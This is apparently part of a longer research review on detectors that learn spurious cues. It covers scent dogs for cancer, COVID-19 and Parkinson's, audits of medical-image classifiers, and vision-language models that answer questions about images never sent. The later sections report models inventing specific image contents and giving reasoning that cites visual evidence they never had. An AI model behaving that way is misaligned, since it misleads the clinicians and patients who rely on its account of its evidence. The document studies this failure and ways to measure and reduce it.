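The system detected early cancers about as well as advanced ones. It found 95% of stage 1 cancers and eight of nine at stage 4, whereas a blood test cited in the article found 17% and 90%, respectively. Half and colleagues present the early detection as an advantage, and it would be a great one, since early cancers are easier to treat. It is also a reason for caution, because one might expect a larger tumour to produce a stronger signal. Either dogs can easily smell even a small tumour, or part of the signal does not come from the tumour.

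The article lists SpotitEarly, the company developing the test, as an affiliation. The company raised and trained the dogs, ran the laboratory and developed the software. The data are not public, partly because they are proprietary. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check, though it does not show that they are wrong. A more convincing trial would recruit people attending ordinary screening, include those with benign tumours, and have an independent group withhold the diagnoses until the dogs' judgements were final.

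### COVID-19 dogs in the laboratory and in the field

During the pandemic, several teams tested their dogs both in controlled conditions and in public places. Each cell below gives sensitivity and then specificity.

| Place | Controlled test | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki airport | 92%, 91% | Too few infections to measure, 99% |
| Medellín, Colombia | 96%, 95% | 69%, 94% |
| California schools | Over 95%, over 95% | 83%, 90% |

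The Helsinki study ran the most careful controlled test. Four dogs each sniffed skin swabs from the same 420 people, 114 of them infected. Participants included outpatients with and without symptoms, so the dogs were less likely than in earlier studies to be responding to a hospital smell. The swabs came in rows of three, and 26 of the 140 rows contained no swab from an infected person.

The dogs had trained only on the original form of the virus. All four alerted to 55 of 62 samples confirmed as that form, but to only 9 of 25 samples of the alpha variant. The researchers concluded that dogs need retraining as a virus changes. That may be right, but the alpha samples were also among the last collected, so they had spent less time in storage. If the dogs had partly learned the smell of older infected swabs, their accuracy would also have fallen.

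At the airport, the dogs screened 303 arriving passengers and correctly passed over 296 of the 300 who had tested negative. They missed all three who had tested positive, although further checks suggested that only one had a current infection. To keep the dogs in practice, the researchers also planted 155 swabs from people known to be infected. The dogs alerted to almost all of them, and including these swabs gave a sensitivity of 97%. But the planted swabs had been in storage while the passengers' swabs were fresh, so the dogs might have told them apart by the swabs' age, which makes the 97% weak evidence of how well they detect infected passengers.

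In Medellín, dogs sniffed people directly. Sensitivity was 96% among hospital patients and staff, but 69% among 550 metro passengers. The metro was noisier and more crowded, and the dogs had not trained for 75 days. Most infected passengers had no symptoms, whereas most infected people in the hospital trial did. The hospital trial was also less strictly blinded, because the training director knew who was infected and clicked a device whenever a dog was right. In the metro nobody knew who was infected, so some of the drop could be due to the loss of his unintentional cues. The trial cannot separate these causes, but the dogs improved within a few hours, which suggests that the unfamiliar surroundings were part of the problem.

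Vesga and colleagues write that the method "detects more than 99% of infected individuals", but the dogs missed nearly a third of the infections. The 99% figure is the negative predictive value, the proportion of uninfected people among those the dogs passed over. Only 3% of the metro passengers were infected, so a dog that never alerted would have scored 97% on this measure.

CIDRAP's *Scent-trained dogs highly accurate in detecting COVID-19 in schools* reports on the Californian trial, in which two dogs sniffed the ankles and feet of students and staff. In 3,897 screenings, the dogs had 85 hits, 18 misses, 383 false alerts and 3,411 correct rejections. Only 18% of the alerts were correct, mainly because few people were infected. The researchers suggested that the dogs did worse than in the laboratory because of noise, wind, other odours and young children.

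The reference standard was a rapid antigen test, which misses some infections, so a few of the false alerts may have been correct, but missed infections can't explain most of them. For all 383 to have been real infections, the antigen test would have had to miss almost four out of five infections. *Sniffer dogs performance is stable over time in detecting COVID-19 positive samples* reports that dogs did better than a rapid antigen test in controlled conditions but had similar sensitivity in the field.

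In *Scent dog identification of samples from COVID-19 patients*, eight dogs with a week's training detected 83% of samples from infected hospital patients, with a specificity of 96%. They might have been smelling general illness rather than the infection. *Discrimination of SARS-CoV-2 Infections From Other Viral Respiratory Infections by Scent Detection Dogs* used people with other respiratory viruses as controls. Its dogs detected 74% of SARS-CoV-2 samples, with a specificity of 95%, so they were not simply responding to any respiratory illness.

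In the same study, the dogs also smelled fluid from laboratory cell cultures, some infected with the COVID-19 virus and the others with related viruses or none. They alerted to 61% of the cultures with the COVID-19 virus and 9% of the rest. Because cell cultures don't differ in age, medication or hospital surroundings as patients do, this is some of the best evidence that infection itself produces an odour dogs can recognise. The lower sensitivity may mean that dogs also use other cues from patients, or only that cells in a dish smell different from a person.

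### Parkinson's disease

*Trained dogs can detect the odor of Parkinson's disease* (2025), by Rooney, Trivedi and colleagues, reports a smaller double-blind trial. Two dogs trained for 38 to 53 weeks on 205 skin swabs from people with and without the disease. The researchers tested them on new swabs, 40 from people with Parkinson's and 60 from controls. The dogs' sensitivities were 70% and 80%, and their specificities were 90% and 98%. *Dogs can detect Parkinson's disease* (2025), an announcement by the charity Medical Detection Dogs, gives only the higher figures, "up to 80%" and "up to 98%".

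The people with Parkinson's in the test had not yet taken any drugs for it, which rules out one of the most obvious spurious cues, the smell of a common Parkinson's drug. The charity also says the dogs detected the disease in people who had other health conditions. Another possible cue is oil on the skin, which Parkinson's often increases. A dog that responded only to oil would still do better than chance, but it would also alert to people who have oily skin but not Parkinson's. Including such people among the controls would show whether this was happening.

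The reference standard is also less certain than a biopsy. Parkinson's has no definitive test, so some of the dogs' apparent errors may have been mistakes in the diagnosis. With 40 patients and two dogs, the trial is good evidence that the swabs from the two groups smelled different, but it gives only a rough idea of how accurate such a test would be in a clinic, where doctors would most want help with patients whose diagnosis is still in doubt.

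## Audits of AI classifiers for spurious cues

Classifiers, like dogs, can learn spurious cues and still pass a properly run test. Developers usually train a classifier on part of a collection of images or recordings and test it on the rest, the held-out data. This test detects a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, as the dogs in Elliker's trial probably memorised individual men's urine. But the held-out cases come from the same clinics, machines and volunteers as the training cases, so a spurious cue that matches the right answer in training also matches it in the test.

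Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which then shows up on the patient's X-rays. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, cites classifiers for collapsed lungs that relied on the drain. Such a classifier can do well on held-out X-rays and still miss untreated patients, who need it most but have no drain.

Researchers look for such cues with four kinds of audit, each of which can miss something.

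| Audit | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compare positive and negative cases that are alike in age, symptoms and other recorded ways | Cues that nobody recorded |
| New site | Test the classifier on cases from hospitals that supplied none of its training data | Cues that are also present at the new site |
| Altered input | Mask, swap or edit part of the input and see whether the output changes | Cues spread over the whole input, or that nobody thought to alter |
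| Implausible target | Train a similar model to predict something the input should not contain | Whether a classifier trained for the real task uses the same cues |

### COVID-19 in recorded voices

Coppock and colleagues used matching to audit the claim that a computer can detect COVID-19 from sound. By July 2022 they had found 93 papers on the idea, 44 of which reported an AUC or similar score above 0.90. In their own study, 67,842 volunteers each recorded a spoken sentence, three sharp breaths out, one forced cough and then three more coughs. The team fixed its analysis plan in advance, so it could not choose the comparison that gave the most striking result.

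The best classifier's AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619 after matching. The way volunteers were recruited explains most of the fall. Many came through the NHS Test and Trace service, where people mostly took a test because they felt ill. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of people in England, and a higher proportion of these volunteers were uninfected. As a result, infected volunteers usually had symptoms and uninfected ones often did not. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 among the volunteers. Coppock and colleagues estimated that it would be about 0.15 in a random sample of the public with 2% infected. A classifier that could detect signs of a sore throat or shortness of breath would therefore perform much better in the study than in general use.

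The team tested the classifier on one set of later recordings and another with regions, ethnic groups and first languages missing from the training data. Neither test exposed the problem. The classifier still did too well because these volunteers had joined by the same routes as those in the training data. When the team also matched the later recordings for symptoms, the AUC dropped to 0.621.

The researchers also tested whether the classifier was better than a questionnaire, using a test set that resembled the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms.

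| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sound alone | 0.733 |
| Reported symptoms and personal details such as age | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

The questionnaire probably did better because the classifier was largely estimating symptoms from sound, while people can report their symptoms directly. The gap is small here, but it was larger in another research group's data set, where the questionnaire scored 0.79 and the classifier 0.68. Adding sound to the questionnaire improved its performance slightly. This improvement may not have come from the sound of infection, since the classifier could also have picked up symptoms that people failed to report.

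It is also unclear whether the AUC of 0.62 left after matching comes from infection. In one check, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If a simpler classifier had been detecting only infection, its AUC should have fallen to 0.5, because none of the recordings now came from an infected person. It fell from 0.60 to 0.55, so the classifier was probably still using some unrecorded cue. They call these checks inconclusive, and their data are compatible with infection producing a faint sound or none.

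Hospital records can create the same problem. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, describes classifiers that seemed to predict hip fractures from X-rays, but whose performance collapsed when researchers balanced patients with and without fractures on their other characteristics and on how hospitals had handled them. *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, also from 2026, tested for this by giving a second model facts from the patients' records but no image. The second model distinguished patients with one kind of knee fracture from those without it as well as the network that was given the X-rays. Almost every fracture patient had also had a CT scan, compared with fewer than half of the others, so the fracture label was close to a record of which patients doctors had chosen to scan.

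The researchers therefore stopped treating that task as a test of reading X-rays and instead had the network sort 128 fractures into six types. Nearly all the patients in this second task had had a CT scan. The network scored 0.168 higher than the model without images, on a scale where guessing scores 0.167. This is better evidence that the network was using information from the X-rays, but with so few patients it is weak evidence of how accurate the network would be elsewhere.

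### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their infected patients from one collection of images and their uninfected patients from another, so a network could tell the two groups apart by any difference between the collections, however trivial. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind from 408 X-rays of infected patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. They built a second data set from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, expecting it to contain fewer spurious cues.

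Networks trained on either data set had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same data set but between 0.70 and 0.76 on X-rays from the other, a loss of about half their advantage over guessing. Training on the Spanish data set did not prevent this drop, although all its images came from one region. DeGrave reports a similar drop for nine other network designs, including some that other teams had built specifically for COVID-19.

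A network may perform worse at new hospitals even if it does not rely on spurious cues. Scientific papers tend to show clear cases, so a network that learned real signs of COVID-19 from them might miss mild cases. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish X-rays so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The performance gap remained, which makes spurious cues the more likely explanation.

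To find the cues, they made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the collections.

The researchers then swapped the letters between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect on either image. In another X-ray, they moved an uninfected patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where infected patients' shoulders tended to be, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

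These swaps are stronger evidence than the maps because they show that changing the cue changes the answer. They don't show how often the cue determines the answer across thousands of patients. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They reason that half of this performance disappears at new hospitals, and that some of the rest may come from cues common to both data sets. This inference is plausible, but they did not measure the proportion directly.

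An audit can also alter the patient instead of the image. DeGrave describes an audit of a skin-cancer classifier with European regulatory approval, in which researchers compared the classifier's output before and after someone marked the skin with violet surgical ink. The mole had not changed, so the ink must have caused the change in output.

### Cues that travel between hospitals

The shared cues limit what a test at a new hospital can show. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 everywhere, a network that recognised a patient's sex would beat guessing at any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise sex at hospitals they were not trained on. The networks can also recognise the projection, which is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

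Hospitals often use the front-to-back projection for patients who are too ill to stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examined 112,104 X-rays from the American collection that DeGrave's team had used. Labels for several abnormalities were more common on the front-to-back images. For consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, the odds were more than three times as high. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the difference. A classifier could therefore use the projection to pick out sicker patients at any hospital that follows the same practice, and a test at that hospital would not reveal that it was doing so.

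Auditors can also search the data for spurious cues before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these can separate infected from uninfected patients, the collection contains that cue. The sharpness and contrast classifiers could do so in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This screen is useful, but it finds only the cues that someone has thought to build a classifier for, so a collection that passes the contrast test could still contain other cues, such as letters in the corner of an image that hint at the diagnosis.

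### Beer and refried beans in knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and Frances Koback trained a simple network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which an X-ray should not show. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from an American study of osteoarthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

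Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes a network's ability to predict bean and beer consumption from knee X-rays to cues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. Nobody thinks that eating beans changes how a knee looks. In a separate paper, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied considerably between the clinics. If diets varied as well, a network that could recognise the clinic would predict diet better than chance. A patient's sex or weight may also have helped, since both affect the knee's appearance and may be related to how much beer someone drinks.

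Removing the cues one at a time did not work well. When the researchers prevented the network from using differences between machines or clinics, it used other patterns instead. It could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

This kind of audit roughly estimates how well a network can do on a particular collection without any medical signal. Suppose another team used the same X-rays to predict future knee pain and reported an AUC of 0.73. The beer result would be a good reason to doubt that the network had found an early sign of damage. It would not prove the team wrong, because pain and beer may be related to the clinic to different degrees.

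A saliency map, which shows where in the image the output is sensitive to changes, would not settle the question either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language people use about AI, points out that the bean predictions came with saliency maps too. These highlighted parts of a knee that had nothing to do with beans, but they might have looked convincing if the network had been predicting arthritis.

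Hill and colleagues limited their claims, because a network that can learn to recognise the clinic when trained on diet does not necessarily use the clinic when trained to find fractures.

### Race in medical images

The beer and bean predictions were weak and obviously spurious. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported a much more accurate prediction that was harder to explain. They trained networks to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, a task that radiologists widely believe is almost impossible.

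Networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays in three large collections with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99. Unlike the COVID-19 networks, they lost very little performance at new hospitals. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. For other types of image, the AUCs were 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

The team then tested several possible explanations. In some tests, they tried to predict race from the suspected cue alone. In others, they removed the cue and used the rest of the image.

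| Possible explanation | What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Only those two facts | 0.61 |
| Diseases | Diagnostic labels only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Diseases | Chest X-rays with no abnormal findings | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Chest X-rays without the brightest areas | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Overall brightness | Average brightness only | 0.50 |
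| Several at once | Age, sex, disease and body size, with no image | 0.64 to 0.65 |

A cue is not enough to explain the result if it gives a low AUC when tested alone, and it is not necessary if the AUC stays high after the cue is removed. By these standards, none of the listed explanations accounts for AUCs above 0.94.

The tests are less decisive than they look, because the recorded facts are cruder than an X-ray. Body-mass index, for example, is a single number, while an X-ray shows how a person's weight is distributed. The researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained after they clipped the brightest areas. When they trained a network on a set in which disease was equally common in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced training set may have been too small.

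Altering the images did not locate the cue here, although it had exposed the letters and shoulders in the COVID-19 study. When the researchers divided X-rays into nine squares, the networks usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. They did somewhat worse with only the lungs, or with everything except the lungs, but neither part was essential. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The networks still performed well after the researchers filtered out the broad shapes until the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. They did better than chance even at a resolution of four pixels by four.

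### Accurate detection without a known cause

Gichoya's team showed that the detection was accurate without knowing what cue the networks were using. Measuring accuracy required only ground truth, in this case the patients' self-reports, so no radiologist had to see the cue. In that respect the study is an encouraging precedent for judging detectors whose signals people can't perceive.

But the evidence of accuracy applies only to conditions like those of the test. A network that recognises race from the way hospitals set their machines could fail when a hospital buys a new one, whereas a new machine should matter less if the network recognises something about the body. The test scores are the same in both cases, so a hospital that doesn't know which cue the network uses can't tell which changes would make the network unreliable, and has to keep testing it.

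The claims a detector's results can support also depend on what is known about the cue it uses. The study supports the claim that networks can predict self-reported race from X-rays in several American hospital systems, but not that X-rays reveal biological differences between races. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. The dogs in Half's cancer trial raise the same problem, since they may have been responding to tumours or to the smell of a clinic.

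### How hospitals take the images

Gichoya and colleagues thought it unlikely that their networks relied on local differences in imaging. The networks worked at other hospitals and when the team used images from a single hospital or a single type of machine. In two of the collections, staff had imaged all the patients in the same places and by the same methods, "presumably independently of race".

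That presumption now looks doubtful. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings do affect the predictions, and that correcting for them made a diagnostic model less likely to overlook disease in underserved groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews this work and describes the patient's position as a major contributor. It also cites Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from only a count of the pixels at each shade of grey. Such a count contains no anatomy, but the patient's size and the machine's exposure can both affect it. Wherever patients of different races tend to visit different departments or arrive at different stages of illness, the settings will differ between them. A test at a new hospital with the same pattern would miss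 the cue, as it would with the front-to-back X-rays.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish White patients from others in ultrasound videos of the heart, and varied how closely race correlated with age or sex in the training data. In the most extreme version with sex, every White patient was male and every other patient was female. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the mix, and at the top of that range the networks predicted race about as well as they predicted age or sex. The networks had little ability to recognise race itself, but they could appear to do so when the data let age or sex stand in for it.

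A simple model given only a list of the patients' other illnesses had an AUC of 0.62, about the same as a network given heart ultrasound videos from the same hospital. Ordinary medical differences could therefore account for much of the result in heart ultrasound. This argument is weaker for chest X-rays, where the networks scored about 0.98 and predictions from the recorded differences scored only 0.65. Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their findings to other kinds of image.

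*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, which could help where masking and blurring have failed. The paper describes training a newer type of network on 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and using the descriptions to look for cues. It concludes that the ability to predict race comes largely from non-biological differences. The descriptions are good for suggesting cues to test, but the network may not use every difference they identify. Showing that it uses a particular feature would require changing that feature and seeing whether the prediction changed. *RoentMod*, another recent system, produces edited versions of real chest X-rays for this kind of experiment.

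### Whether diagnostic classifiers use race

Developers have since replaced most of the networks from 2020 to 2022, so the old scores are weak evidence about current products. The concern has shifted to foundation models, large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding spurious cues in what such models have learned, warns that a single cue in a foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which differences between racial groups were more pronounced inside a foundation model than inside a network trained for a single disease.

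Information about race inside a diagnostic model doesn't prove that the model uses it to make diagnoses, and researchers disagree about how often models do. MIT News (2024) reports that the models that best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups, which suggests that they use it. But Glocker's team found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs, so training on disease seemed to have added little. Gaps in diagnosis also tended to disappear once the team allowed for age, sex and how common each disease was.

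Sutariya and Petersen tested whether removing parts of the image would help. They trained networks to diagnose 11 conditions from about 34,000 chest X-rays. They then froze each network and trained a small additional part to predict race from what the network had learned. The table gives the results for 51,627 patients from a different hospital system. The last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

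| Preparation of the X-ray | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjusted | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Even without any preparation, race was much harder to predict here than in Gichoya's study, where the AUCs were about 0.98. This is probably mainly because Gichoya's team trained whole networks to detect race, whereas these networks had learned to detect disease. The researchers had also taken precautions against spurious cues, such as using only frontal images and one X-ray per patient. The result suggests that a diagnostic network may retain only a little of the racial information in the image.

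Cropping reduced that information further with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Blacking out the surroundings reduced it more, but the diagnoses became less accurate, perhaps because the sharp edge of the mask created a new artificial pattern. Neither method had much effect on X-rays from the original hospital.

The last column is a reason for caution about this type of audit. Blacking out the surroundings removed the most racial information but left the gap between groups unchanged, while adjusting the contrast removed none and the gap narrowed slightly. The differences are small and could be due to chance. Still, a network with less information about race is not necessarily fairer, so a hospital that wants equally good diagnoses for all its patients should measure the gap directly.

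## Tests that remove the signal

DeGrave's team altered parts of an X-ray to learn which parts a network relied on. A cruder test removes the whole signal, leaves everything else in place and scores the detector against the original answers. If the detector is still accurate when there is nothing to perceive, its original score did not measure perception. Unlike a dog in a blank trial, which is right not to respond, a detector that sensibly declines to answer scores zero on this test, and a high score counts against it.

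A fall in accuracy shows only that the detector used something in the input, which could be a spurious cue. For example, a network that recognised COVID-19 patients by the lettering on their X-rays would also fail on a blank image.

### Images that nobody sent

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about pictures without sending any images. The questions covered 20 subjects and included one about what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. The team counted a response as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

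Many of the responses were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing scans and photographs, 200 times for each of five image types. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so they resemble a failed upload more than a forgotten one.

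### The mirage score

Invented descriptions don't prove that a model's test scores are inflated. To measure that, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks, or sets of questions with known answers, both with and without the images. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

One of the benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM, has 2,000 medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of them correctly (877) without images and 65.5% with images. Its mirage score, which is the first figure divided by the second, was 67%. Across the six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. An earlier test in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gave a similar result. GPT-5 scored 80.9 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with images and 67.6 without, which would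 be a mirage score of 84%.

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. Random answers to five-option questions are right 20% of the time, and subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without images lowers its score from 67% to 52%. The problem is worse for yes/no questions, the only kind that Asadi and colleagues used from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that was right 75% of the time with images could get a mirage score of 67% by tossing a coin when the images were removed.

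Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but some of their own results contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 percentage points.

To test how well a model could do from text alone, the team trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions gives away many answers. It is weaker evidence about how the leading models got their scores, because the small model was trained specifically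 on this benchmark. The radiologists had no comparable chance to learn the benchmark's patterns.

### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a mathematical explanation. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the right answer. The best possible model that ignores images does worse than the best model that uses them by this amount:

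extra penalty = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains once the items after the bar are known. Suppose the answer to a type of yes/no question is "no" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per question, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally common. More predictable answers therefore put less pressure on a model to use the image.

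Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so they don't train the model to decline when it encounters one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model responds as if the image most likely to accompany the question were present. People tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy, which could explain why the invented scans so often showed disease.

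### Guessing, and reasoning about a missing image

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks. In one condition they asked only the question, and in the other they also said that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was lower in 23 subjects and higher in five.

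Their explanation is that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues in the question, whereas a model that proceeds as if it had the image also draws on patterns from similar questions in its training. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. But they did not examine the model's internals, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who ask models to guess will miss some of the questions that models can answer from text. MMMU-Pro's designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the benchmark without images.

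The models' written reasoning didn't reveal that the image was missing either. The models often left out the clue that had probably produced the answer and described an image that would justify the answer, in the same terms they use for real images. Someone checking the reasoning would find a coherent argument from visual evidence, and the answer might be right. To detect the missing image, they would have to check what the model received or compare its responses with and without the image.

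### Filtering out compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for making existing benchmarks fairer:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, and remove whatever else it can answer.
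4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, omitting the third step. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions, the models answered 456, 468 and 335 correctly without images. Removing every question that at least one model had answered correctly without images left 240. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remaining questions.

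Much of this filtering could be due to luck. If three models guessed independently at five-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, less than the 70% that random guessing would have flagged. It also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions that weren't yes/no, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

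The filter also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, since no model gets those right without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are good only for comparing the models used in the filtering. It might be better to ask each question several times with the options reordered, and remove only those a model keeps getting right.

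Whether a benchmark needs images at all varies greatly. Ahmed and colleagues report these average accuracies for their five models:

| Questions about | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays (from VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% |

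A length limit cut off some responses, which probably lowered the scores on harder questions. Even so, a high DocVQA score is good evidence that a model can read a document, while the MedXpertQA-MM score in this set-up gives almost no information about a model's vision.

### Whether models use the images they get

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from the patient's history may still examine the scan. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM rose by 22 points when it was given the images, so it must have used some of them.

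Researchers can test whether a particular answer depends on the image by swapping in an image that calls for a different answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that even the systems that used X-rays kept about half of their correct answers when researchers swapped in an X-ray with the opposite label. A system can therefore depend on the image for some questions and ignore it for others.

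Counting changed answers in a swap test exposes failures to respond to the swap that comparing accuracy can largely hide. In *ModaLens* (2026), each of 427 image swaps changed the correct answer, but the answers given changed in only 7% of cases. Accuracy fell only from 58% to 46%, because many answers that were wrong for the first image were right for the second.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations of two open models showed when an answer given with an image had not depended on it. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response without the image, and not mirage-like if the model then responded that it could not see an image. They reworded each question four times to find pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations,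 told the two kinds of response apart with 57% to 81% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the response reached 45% to 67%.

Another probe compared the activations with and without the image and reached 97% on radiology questions. The labels came from the same comparison, which weakens the result. They are also uncertain, since a model could give the same answer with and without the image and still have used the image when it was there. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false internal picture. They offer this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

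### Newer models and training to decline

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, an unrelated image or a black one. Their published rates count mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of invalid images that the models accepted:

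| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The rates in the first column are probably too high. The automatic judge checked only for expressions of uncertainty, so it also counted accurate descriptions of the wrong image as mirages. When Ahmed and colleagues compared a similar judge with human labels, people agreed that only about half of the responses it reported as mirages were mirages. The laboratories have since released stronger models, whose rates may differ. The second column suggests that the tested models could often recognise an unsuitable image when asked to, but did not do so by default.

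Ahmed and colleagues tried to change that default by training ten smaller models. They first trained the part that links images to text to match questions with the right images. They then showed each model every training question with the same four kinds of image that Miah's team had used, and trained it to decline unless the image was the right one. Across 15 training runs, the share of invalid images that produced mirages fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the results were:

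| Image shown | Mirages before training | Mirages after training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 74% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | 24% | 3.5% |
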